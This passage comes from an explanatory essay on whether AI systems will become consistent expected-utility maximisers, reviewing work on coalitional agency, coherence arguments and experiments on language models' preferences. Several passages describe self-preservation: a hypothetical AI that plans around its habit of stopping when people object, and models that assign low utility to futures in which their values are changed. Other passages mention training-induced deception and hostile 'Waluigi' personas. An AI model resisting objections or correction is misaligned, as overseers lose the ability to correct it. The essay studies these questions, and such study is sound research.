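Ngo takes these difficulties as hints that expected utility theory is missing something basic about agents, though one can also treat them as practical difficulties that any ideal theory leaves out. In the couple's case, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 2 if they choose Atlanta instead of Boston. An agent with fixed weights will choose Boston if Alice's weight is less than twice Bob's, and Atlanta if it is more, whether or not California was ever an option. The couple's choice in each problem maximises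 some weighted sum, but no single set of weights gives Boston in one problem and Atlanta in the other.

Like David and John with their two weeks of pizza, the couple need a single set of weights only for the decisions they can foresee. A coalition can bargain again when an unforeseen decision comes up, whereas a maximiser keeps its old weights.

Another critic argued that coalitions are unstable because the subagents could choose a leader at random. Ngo replied that choosing that way is very far from the Pareto frontier. He is right in the square-root example, where a random leader who takes all ten cakes gives each member an expected utility of about 1.6, compared with 2.2 from an even split. But if the members value cake linearly and their costs are equal, a random leader is as good as any other arrangement.

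### Procedures that reward honesty

Since members can lie about their utilities, Ngo wants coalitions to use incentive-compatible procedures, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. His simplest example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. A cutter who divides the cake evenly is sure to get half.

The example is imperfect, because a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes can exploit them. Suppose half the cake is chocolate, and Bob cares only about chocolate while Alice likes both halves equally. Alice can cut an all-chocolate piece containing slightly more than half of the chocolate. Bob will take it, and she will keep about three quarters of the cake. The rule guarantees a fair minimum but doesn't prevent this kind of strategy.

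A coalition could also give each subagent sole control over one type of decision, let a randomly chosen subagent decide, hold votes, or let one subagent choose who decides. Members can use these procedures to control how the coalition handles problems they didn't foresee when they made the agreement. Ngo therefore expects realistic agents to bargain over procedures rather than outcomes, because bargaining over outcomes would require them to agree in advance on what to do in every possible situation.

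A procedure has no obvious beliefs or goals of its own, which makes the coalition's behaviour hard to predict. Ngo tries to recover such beliefs and goals, starting from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can either revise it or act to make it come true, and a goal is a prediction so rigid that acting is easier. Ngo thinks the theory lacks an account of how goals within one agent compete, and suggests a different mechanism for each part of decision-making.

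Subagents can combine their conflicting predictions through a prediction market, where they trade shares that pay out if a claim turns out to be true. The market's prices serve as the beliefs of the whole agent. If a share that pays $1 costs 60 cents, a subagent that thinks the claim is 70% likely expects to make 10 cents by buying it. A subagent can also profit by trading when two prices are logically inconsistent. The standard method is instead to average the predictions, giving more weight to the more confident subagents, but this rewards subagents for misstating their confidence.

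*Auctions for actions.* A complicated plan needs one subagent to control many steps. If the agent adopted the plan that a subagent claimed to value most, subagents would exaggerate how much they value their plans. Ngo proposes that they bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns. A subagent that expects a reward of 8 then has no reason to bid more than 8.

Later events can settle a disagreement about predictions but not one about values. For values, Ngo favours random ballots, in which members vote for their favourite option and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. This produces a probability distribution over outcomes, so the agent can judge a plan by how closely its expected results match that distribution.

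Ngo expects subagents to bargain over their votes and form coalitions around compromises. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite option at 1 and the other's at 0. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5. If a compromise is worth 0.7 to both, they do better by agreeing to vote for it. But a subagent that secretly votes for its favourite instead expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and leaves the other with 0.35. So the compromise needs a binding promise too. Ngo also notes that members have a reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

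Economists have studied markets, auctions and votes separately, but Ngo does not prove that they would stay incentive-compatible when combined in one agent. For example, a subagent might accept a loss in the prediction market if moving the price made its favourite plan look better. Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is the conjecture that maximisers bargaining over procedures would often end up with something like this design. He describes the work so far as vague and tentative.

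### More influence for better predictors

The main formal result that Ngo cites for the hypothesis comes from Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which Critch and Russell later illustrated with bets on the colour of a cake. The result extends Harsanyi's theorem to members who hold different beliefs. Under any policy on the Pareto frontier, the agent updates its members' weights as the cake-sharing robot did, according to how well each member predicted what the agent has observed. Small differences in accuracy compound over time. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and every day Alice gives a 60% probability to what then happens while Bob gives it 50%. Her weight is 1.2 times his after one day and about 6.2 times his after ten, or 86% of the total.

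Ngo interprets this as evidence that bargaining would lead to some form of prediction market, since a market also gives more influence to traders who predict well. But the theorem does not involve markets, and the problem of honesty does not arise in it because it assumes that the members know one another's beliefs from the start and do not change their own in response. Critch and Russell say that future work should remove this assumption. As with the cake, the agreement also has to be binding, because a member who has predicted badly will end up with little influence over what the agent does, however much it has at stake.

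### Agents composed of agents

Ngo wants his theory to be scale-free, so that the same account applies to a subagent, a person, a company and a country. Jan Kulveit has called for a theory of this kind too. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a dialogue with the AI model Claude, he sets three requirements for it:

1. The objects at every level have the same mathematical type. Kulveit would reject a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent.
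2. The theory can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense.
3. The objects represent beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. A company may want its employees to be more loyal, for example.

Kulveit counts a group as an agent if treating it as one helps us predict what it does. An ant colony might pass this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre would probably fail. He hopes for a theory that could define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, but does not claim to have one. He compares the present state of the subject to the study of conflict and cooperation before game theory.

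A reader of Kulveit's dialogue offered a toy model in which a choice counts as intended if some beliefs and utility function would make it the single best choice. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss, each may have intended to, for example because each thinks the other would anticipate any fixed choice. But they cannot have intended it as a pair, because tossing two coins only averages the results of the fixed choices, so some fixed pair of choices is always at least as good. By this test, Alice and Bob's coalition would not count as an agent when it tosses a coin for the cake. A theory of coalitions that randomise for fairness would need a broader test.

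Critics have also asked where the division into subagents ends. A simple chess engine, for example, can play well without subagents. Ngo answers that the division ends with subagents whose tasks are very narrow, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He is willing to describe those as utility maximisers.

### Theorems about groups of subagents

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) develop a model that meets at least the first of Kulveit's requirements. Every agent, and every group of agents, is a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, an agent gives high probability to the outcomes it aims for. An outcome's utility is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. Lee and colleagues chose this definition because the standard training of language models maximises the same quantity.

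The members form a group by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, we raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale them so that the probabilities add up to one. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities and converting it back into probabilities. If P is the group's distribution and Pᵢ is a member's own, that member gains from joining when:

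Σ P(o)·log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o)·log Pᵢ(o)

where both sums run over all outcomes o. For example, two subagents both like sausage pizza best, but differ over pepperoni and mushroom. The last column gives the first subagent's expected utility under each distribution, using natural logarithms:

| Who decides | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Sausage | First subagent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 20% | 1% | 79% | −0.55 |
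| Second subagent | 1% | 20% | 79% | −1.12 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.53 |
| Simple average | 10.5% | 10.5% | 79% | −0.84 |

The first subagent does slightly better in the pool than alone, and by symmetry so does the second. Pooling makes the options that one of them strongly dislikes less likely and the option they both favour more likely.

Lee and colleagues prove that groups in which every member gains exist whenever there are at least three outcomes, but not when there are only two. With two outcomes, the pooled probabilities lie between those of the members. If one subagent gives an outcome 80% and another gives it 60%, pooling lowers the chance of the first subagent's favourite outcome, so that subagent loses. Even with many outcomes, some sets of subagents cannot all gain under any weights. Where a group does benefit all its members, groups with slightly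 different distributions can too.

They also prove that simple averaging can never benefit some members without harming others. Averaging is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which is how random ballots work when nobody bargains. So in this model, Ngo's voting proposal can make everyone better off only if the members first agree on binding compromises.

A subagent's gain from pooling depends on the assumption that, acting alone, it would sample from its own distribution. The first subagent gets −0.55 alone because it ends up with sausage only 79% of the time. If it could choose sausage every time, it would get −0.24, the highest utility available to it, and no pool could improve on that. The theorems therefore describe subagents that act by sampling from their predictions, as a language model does when it generates text, and not subagents that pick their best option.

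Two further results limit how far the model supports a scale-free theory. A member can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, so an agreement that benefits every member may still harm a subagent. Any agent in the model can also be split into two or more different subagents, in any number. Finding a way to split a neural network's behaviour into subagents is therefore no evidence that the network contains them. As with the veto committee, someone would have to look inside the system to find out.

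Lee and colleagues apply the model to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier for a user to bring out a hostile persona. In their model, developers increase the weight of a helpful component while keeping the system's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the weights of the other components on the helpful side do not fall, and the permitted change in behaviour is small enough, the weight of some opposing component must rise to offset the increase. This follows almost directly from the limit on how much behaviour can change, so the effect need not occur when training can change behaviour more.

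Lee and colleagues also prove that, under the same limit on change, developers can reduce bad behaviour more by bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it than by only strengthening the helpful one. The proof is approximate and holds for small changes. They use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as names for components of the mathematics, and do not claim to have identified such personas inside any trained model.

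## Whether training and reflection push an AI towards one consistent goal

An agent can keep its preferential gaps, or the separate interests of its members, and still avoid sure losses. Whether real AI systems will stay that way depends on how developers train them, what customers pay for, and what the systems do when they examine their own goals. These pressures might turn a system with conflicting tendencies into a near expected utility maximiser, or they might fade long before that happens.

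### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that coherence alone predicts nothing dangerous, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. One of his examples is a robot that twitches at random. Let h be everything that has happened so far and let a be an action. Define:

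U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step and any other policy would score less, so the robot maximises this function perfectly. Yet it gathers no resources and does nothing to protect its off switch. (If the robot can break down, the function needs a small repair. One wrong move might prolong the robot's life and earn it more points later, so the function must pay nothing after the first wrong move.)

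The construction works because the utility function scores whole histories. Omohundro's driver, who goes round in circles, also maximises such a function. Money pumps show a mistake only if we assume that the agent cares about states of the world and not about the exact path it took. Shah argues that this assumption must come from outside the theorems.

By contrast, a robot whose goal was to twitch as often as possible would have reason to guard against breakdowns and collect spare parts. Both robots maximise expected utility, so we cannot tell from that which one to worry about.

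Shah also imagines a universe in which an AI can predict everything with certainty. The AI would need no probabilities, and the axioms would require little more of it than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too, but nobody would conclude that an AI will take over just because it ranks outcomes consistently.

Shah does not conclude that AI will be harmless, because he thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, for reasons to do with the builders. One reader thought simplicity could be reason enough to expect such systems, since a policy that assigned an arbitrary action to every history would need a lookup table larger than the universe. Shah replied that twitching at random is also simple, because it needs only a random number generator.

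### Grace's force towards coherence

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but says it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. She adds that an agent's coherence depends on what goes on inside it as well as on what it does.

In one of her examples, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. A utility function that favours exactly these three purchases would fit this sequence. But suppose the program prefers better memberships, also prefers its user to have money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the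 next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

Grace compares this to two parked cars. In the first, a couple are happy to sit and talk. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree will probably drive off eventually.

Grace also thinks that removing inconsistencies should make agents more goal-directed on average, and should rarely produce anything like the twitching robot. Suppose an agent will trade a red ball for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen, whether it is buying or selling. It can buy a red ball for fifteen blue balls, sell it for ten, and lose five each time. She expects such an agent to settle on a single price, such as twelve, and thinks it is much less likely to come to value that exact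 series of trades. With a single price, the agent wants roughly what it wanted before and wastes less, so it will usually be more effective.

The agent could also stop the loss without settling on a single price, by buying only below ten and selling only above fifteen, as Bewley's cautious bettor does with rain tickets. It would then have a preferential gap between a red ball and, say, twelve blue ones. Grace's argument is about waste, so it gives an agent that has stopped wasting things no further reason to fill its gaps. Any remaining pressure would have to come from gains the agent misses, like the ones David and John got through their contract.

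The push towards consistency also leaves odd but consistent values unchanged. An agent that values red balls at fifteen blue balls each on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no inconsistency to fix. Its owner may still want to change those values. For example, an owner who has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball will want to adjust an AI that pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday.

Grace does not claim to know how strong the force is. People still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. In the discussion that followed, she and Shah came close to agreement. They thought the force was probably absent in a system with no goals, and that it pulls systems with weak or conflicting goals towards having stronger goals, but neither knew how strongly.

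In the comments on Grace's post, Ngo objected that nobody can yet say what an agent's internal preferences are. Grace's definition ultimately relies on how the agent tends to behave, which brings back Shah's problem. Ngo compares utility to the health points of video game characters. Nobody could design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible, even though real people do die if they suffer enough damage and a points system might help doctors decide whom to treat first.

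### Selection by training and markets

Training can supply the reason Shah found missing. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to produce more of the behaviour that earns reward. If the reward depends on how a task turns out, a policy that runs in circles earns less than one that goes straight to the result, so training makes the circular policy less likely. One commenter under Shah's post argued that training would eliminate the strange preferences over histories that his objection relies on. Another replied that this was a good argument of the kind Shah had asked for.

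How far the pressure goes depends on how much of an AI's behaviour comes from reward. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, contrasts reward with imitation in *Foom & Doom 2*. A language model first learns to predict human text, and it picks up human habits and desires along with the text. Byrnes illustrates this with partly made-up chances of a model answering a hard mathematical question correctly:

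| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After imitating text | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

On these figures, imitation multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and both kinds of reinforcement learning together multiply it by 300. Byrnes therefore thinks reinforcement learning in language models mostly selects among patterns the model has already learned by imitation. He warns that this could change as developers use more reinforcement learning, because training on checkable tasks selects for success by any means. His concern is deception, but the difference also matters for consistency, because imitation tends to preserve the conflicting motives of human writers, while rewarding success removes the conflicts that get in the way of it.

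A reader of Grace's post pointed out that a system that keeps losing in one kind of situation can learn a simple fix for that situation without changing its preferences. Selection also stops when there is nothing left to improve. DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play takes so little ability that further training on the game would not produce a powerful optimiser.

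After training, competition continues to push agents towards consistency. In another of Grace's examples, a company has three chief executives in turn, each with different ideas. One expands into textiles, and the next cuts everything outside the core business. A rival with one plan would waste less. But agents mainly lose out to competitors by wasting things they compete for, such as money. Grace expects competition to make agents consistent about the resources they need to survive, which leaves open what they want those resources for.

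Customers and developers can also reshape an AI, and they want one that suits them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) questions whether coherence gives them any further reason to reshape it. If an owner's preferences have gaps, a faithful assistant's preferences may have the same gaps.

The consistent agent might also be a larger system that includes the trained network. A model without stable aims of its own could still carry out a project with a single goal if a program kept restarting it with the same objective and discarded any work that did not help. Inconsistency in the network would then be little evidence that the whole system is inconsistent.

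### An agent that edits itself

Omohundro expected a capable AI to inspect its own design and repair it. AI Impacts lists four things that have to be true before an agent will do this:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to be worth its attention.
- The prospect of loss makes it want to become consistent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Detecting inconsistent preferences can take a lot of work because inconsistency is a relation between preferences. An agent with 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to compare, and more than 166 million groups of three that could contain a cycle. Checking them all makes sense only if the losses from inconsistency are likely to outweigh the effort of the search, and many of the options will never come up together.

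The condition about motivation is not trivial. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can swap $2 for an apple, and then the apple for $1, without minding either trade. It dislikes having lost a dollar overall, but nothing in its preferences determines which of these judgements it should revise. Grace, who has raised this puzzle, has the impression that people do become more consistent over time. She wants an explanation, since without one it is hard to know whether the same would happen in an alien mind.

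An agent may also be unable to change its preferences because they have no single location. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is spread through the whole mind rather than contained in one piece of brain, one concept or one plan. For example, someone who meets an old friend may feel brief warmth without reviving the habits that used to make up the friendship. Rewriting such a value would require changing many parts of the mind together. The essay leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind would keep its values separate from the rest.

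Reflection could also favour some parts of an agent over others. One reader of Shah's post suggested that if only part of an AI is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. For example, an AI might plan how to finish projects and also have a habit of stopping when someone objects. When it plans, it can identify the habit as an obstacle and find ways round it, but the habit involves no planning that would protect it. Shah thought this seemed right, but said that proving it would require some assumption about the rest of the AI. If the AI also cared about respecting objections, for instance, it could use its planning to protect the habit.

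### Goals that become more systematic

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes a route to consistency that doesn't depend on losses, in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Beliefs can change in the same way, as when physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example for values is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring primarily about maximising welfare.

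An AI might begin with values such as obedience, human morality, curiosity and gaining access to more tools, because training rewarded behaviour that fits them. Ngo worries that it could come to treat curiosity and access to tools as instances of gaining power over the world. It could also combine human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards all agents, so such changes in its values are not always harmful. Ngo thinks they would be hard to predict or detect.

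In his account, a tendency towards simplicity competes with a tendency to preserve existing values and goals, which he calls conservatism. The usual training methods favour simple solutions, and developers are likely to reinforce this because simplicity helps a model handle new tasks. But each training step changes a network only slightly, and its earlier layers can be harder to change than its later ones. Developers may also build in conservatism, since a system whose core motives kept shifting would be unreliable.

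Ngo sees conservatism as a reason to doubt the scenario, associated with Yudkowsky, in which an AI ends up wanting to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape. An AI that still had its earlier values would find that goal alien and undesirable, and would hesitate to adopt it. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people because they have more memory and data, and so less need to simplify. Their values could also narrow. For example, an AI that values resources in general, and then trains only where money is the only resource, might come to value only money.

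A critic in the comments questioned why an agent would systematise its values at all. If it values X, Y and Z and finds that W sums them up, it still cares about X, Y and Z. It can use W as a shortcut and check now and then that the shortcut works. Someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the gear does in the machine. The critic thought that people drift towards broader values because they lose track of which values were only shortcuts, a mistake an ideal agent would not make.

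Ngo replied that the old values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone with two moral rules may have no way to decide what to do when the rules conflict, and may not even know what counts as a lie. A broader principle can settle such questions. He thinks a capable mind will notice and correct the parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

This is a good reason to expect some change, but not necessarily towards simplicity. Another reader pointed out that an agent can handle a conflict by adding a special case in which one rule wins, just as experts' rules become more detailed and full of exceptions with practice. Such an agent would become more decisive while its values became more complicated. People seem both to simplify their values and to add exceptions. Ngo notes that they have a strong urge to systematise their moral views but rarely feel one about their taste in food.

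### Doubts that any ideal model fits

Grace and Ngo both start from an agent that already has preferences or values to be made consistent. Shard theory, a hypothesis about how people and trained AI systems acquire values, describes that starting point differently. On this view, reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, in the kinds of situation where they did so, but the system does not come to want reward itself. This produces a set of "shards", each of which influences decisions only in certain contexts. A person might be motivated by health at the gym and by hospitality at a friend's dinner table, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

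DragonGod draws on shard theory to question the focus on expected utility maximisers. Evolution has produced generally capable creatures, but none of them maximises expected utility. DragonGod knows of no training method that selects for such an agent, and suspects that someone would have to design it explicitly, which nobody knows how to do for a complicated environment. DragonGod still regards AI as a threat to humanity's future, but thinks discussing these maximisers is somewhere between distracting and actively harmful. One supporting claim, that the most capable AI systems are not agents, is now badly out of date, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

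*Value systematization* is sympathetic to shard theory but warns that negotiation between shards could produce a coalition that leaves some of them with almost no power. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty is only a means to an end, and start lying whenever it is useful. So an AI's initial mix of many shards is weak evidence about the values it will end up with.

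SJ Beard, who studies existential risk, argued in 2026 that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is and not just our interests in it. Beard draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, in which statements about whether someone is the same person summarise other facts, and the summary can break down in unusual cases. Beard thinks that "agent" similarly summarises facts about how a system models itself, processes information and maintains its boundaries. People who forget this tend to treat utility maximisation as what real agents do, and everything else as an imperfect version of it. Beard argues that money pumps cannot justify treating utility maximisation this way, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid them.

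Beard also worries that the theory could be self-fulfilling. The physicist Leo Szilard once told Manhattan Project workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This made the workers more careful but did not change how the uranium behaved. Describing AIs as single-minded could change how they behave, because an AI may learn from those descriptions, and developers who expect it to be single-minded may train it accordingly. Beard notes that reflection can lead people in different directions. Some subordinate everything to a single purpose, while others seek balance or try to become less attached to their goals.

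Several people who replied accepted much of this but defended agency as a concept. One said that if usefulness in science is enough to make something a natural kind, agency qualifies as much as many concepts in biology do. They added that expected utility theory is about rationality, and that active inference and coalitional agency describe agents without using that theory. Another argued that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that moves, senses and handles things. On this view, an agent is naturally a loose bundle of heuristics, and a utility function meant to capture a person's behaviour would be at least as complex as their genome and would still fail in places.

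A more practical reply was that researchers don't get to choose. An AI that could run companies or trade shares by itself would make a great deal of money, so someone will try to build it. Beard answered that this is incomplete, because people in firms also act from altruism and concern for their reputation, and firms could not function if they didn't. The economic argument gives a strong reason to expect AIs that reliably achieve the goals people set them, but a company can profit from such an AI even if the AI has no complete ranking of every possible outcome.

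*We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, which has some common principles and a great variety of mechanisms. Its author thinks that expected utility maximisation works well as a model of ideal agents, but doubts that an equally clean theory exists for agents with limited computing power. One critic replied that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits are relaxed. The author agreed that any clean theory would have to do this, but did not think this showed that such a theory exists.

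### How to tell whether the pressure is stalling

Several groups have begun to measure how consistent AI systems' choices are, but consistency could rise either because training is producing one underlying goal or because the AI has only learned to avoid particular losses. Choices that training never rewarded or punished would be more informative. If there is one underlying goal, an AI should put the same relative value on two things even in situations unlike any it trained on. If it has only learned to avoid particular losses, its valuations should agree where training penalised mistakes and vary elsewhere.

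How an AI resolves new conflicts between its values would also be evidence of whether it is moving towards one goal. When two values clash for the first time, the AI might apply a principle that also predicts its choices in other cases, or it might make an exception that covers only that case. A growing list of exceptions would suggest that it was becoming more decisive without acquiring a single goal.

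Preferential gaps need a separate test, since an agent can stop making wasteful trades and still have them. Researchers could use Thornley's method of adding a small bonus to one option, provided they also tried it on comparisons that the AI rarely faces. If successive AIs made fewer wasteful trades but small bonuses still didn't change their choices, the pressure towards one consistent goal would be stopping once the losses stopped.

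Self-modification is harder to test safely, but a developer could ask an AI to propose changes to its own values without carrying them out. The AI might propose to fix only the conflicts that had left it worse off, and keep the rest of its values even where it could not rank them. Ngo's conservatism predicts this kind of proposal. If the AI instead offered to give up things it had valued for their own sake to get a simpler goal, it would be showing the process he fears.

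## What experiments on AI systems show about consistency and internal conflict

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that language models' choices fit a single utility function better as the models become more capable. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told each model to choose one by replying only "A" or "B". They repeated each prompt ten times in most experiments, and they swapped the order of the outcomes in case a model favoured one letter.

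Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they gave every outcome two numbers: an average utility μ, and a variance σ² that measures how much its utility fluctuates. The chance that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any difference into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, that probability is 50%. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is 84%.

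Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, made more decisive choices, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices better. They also made fewer cyclic choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

The larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility. The utility they gave to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but the fitted function still did not predict many of their answers.

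A linear formula could estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity, and was more accurate for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. But the result does not show that a model has only one scale, because if a network held separate scores for two members of a committee, a linear formula could read off a weighted sum of them just as easily.

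Larger models also tended more strongly to give low utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show current models actively resist changes to their values.

### Answers that depend on wording and mood

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the way they presented questions affected their results. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, and when the questions contained typing errors, used different labels or followed a long extract from a software project. But these checks compare whole sets of utilities, which can correlate strongly even if many close comparisons come out differently, because most of the correlation comes from easy cases, such as preferring a cash prize to an asteroid impact.

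Surface features matter most when options are close. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied questions with several good answers and no clear winner, such as what to name a child. They examined 29 features of the possible answers, including length, alphabetical order and sound, and found that models had strong, repeatable preferences for or against some of them. A model that always picks the same option may therefore be responding to the word rather than to the outcome it describes. Rewording can also flip a model's answer when it compares facts (*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, 2025).

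A model's choices can also conflict with what it claims to value. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models satisfied these consistency conditions more often when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied most closely, nearly always chose the option worth more money on average. A model that chooses this way would turn down a sure $5 for a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average.

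Yet when the prompt told the model to act out fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When the prompt called for anger, it gambled more, even when the sure sum was worth more than the gamble. Someone who controls the prompt could make money by telling the model to act out fear, buying its 10% chance of $100 for $5, then removing that instruction and selling the chance back for $9.

Wentworth's traveller, whose preference between Boston and New York depended on the route, was safe from this kind of loss because the traveller could not switch routes. Treating a model's mood as hidden state also explains its choices, but the model is still exposed to the loss because prompts can switch its mood back and forth.

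Tak and colleagues also report a reversed endowment effect. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, as we would expect of an agent that keeps what it has. The reasoning models tended to ask less than they would pay, which is some evidence that they do not follow the veto committee's rule of keeping the status quo.

### What a forced choice can hide

Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. But when a model must answer "A" or "B", its answer cannot express a preferential gap, and an arbitrary choice may look like indifference or even a preference.

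When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and always chose the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model uses "always pick A" to express indifference, and they count such answers as a 50–50 split. They found that counting them this way made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

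The example shows that GPT-4o's answers depended on the options, but it does not distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. An agent with a gap between $3,000 and a car can still prefer $10,000 to the car, because a large enough improvement often produces a preference. Asking whether GPT-4o preferred $3,010 to the car would have helped tell the two apart.

A third explanation for always picking the same letter is that the model has barely engaged with the question. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas and collected 40 answers to each dilemma from each model, swapping the option labels for half of them. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order, so averaging the two orders made it look perfectly balanced between the options.

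Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the options on 61% of dilemmas when run through a subscription program, 39% through the developer's direct interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share fell from 100% to 22%. A model choosing at random would have the same majority letter in both orders about 34% of the time, so only the high figures are evidence that a model favoured a fixed letter. As this pattern disappeared, both models made much more definite choices. Won and colleagues do not claim that these later answers reveal the models' true values, but the results show that a 50–50 split does not prove indifference.

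A sweetening test would separate these explanations. It uses the method of adding a dollar to the egg, but it adds a small bonus to each option in turn. The researcher first checks that the model reliably notices the bonus, then sees whether the bonus changes the choice between the two original options. Suppose a model picks the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 95% of the time, and splits evenly between the egg and the album. If noise affects every option equally, the test should give these results:

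| Comparison, averaged over both orders | Indifferent model | Model with a gap | Model that always answers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg + $1 chosen over egg | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Album + $1 chosen over album | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Egg chosen over album | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Egg + $1 chosen over album | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Album + $1 chosen over egg | 95% | 50% | 50% |

The researcher would also need to reword the options, since a model with a gap in its preferences might always choose the shorter word. A model with complete preferences might have only a rough estimate of how much it values an egg or an album. It would easily rank an egg with a dollar above an egg alone, yet still be unsure how either compares with the album. If more reasoning made the extra dollar affect its choice between the egg and the album, that would suggest the model had been uncertain about a ranking it already had,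 because a gap should remain after the extra reasoning.

No published study appears to have run this test on a language model's own preferences, although researchers have trained simpler agents to have gaps in their preferences so that they accept shutdown. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that no study has shown that language models can identify two options as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

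Letting a model answer "can't decide" may not reveal gaps in its preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which models receive a list of preferences that leaves some options unranked. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. The task concerns the listed preferences, not the model's own, but a model that overlooks gaps in a written list may also overlook gaps in its own preferences.

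Training may encourage this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers often collect data on human preferences by making people choose between two answers. If people cannot say that neither answer is better, a model trained on their choices has little chance to learn when they would have said so.

The good fit in *Utility Engineering* does not rule out gaps either. Each outcome has its own variance, so the fit can give the album a very large variance. The formula then predicts a nearly even split between the album and either version of the egg, while still predicting that the egg with a dollar beats the plain egg. The fit gets worse once the list also includes the album with a dollar, because the formula would wrongly predict an even split between the two albums. A poor fit can therefore reveal a gap only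 if the list of outcomes includes slightly better versions of both options.

### Several rankings in one model

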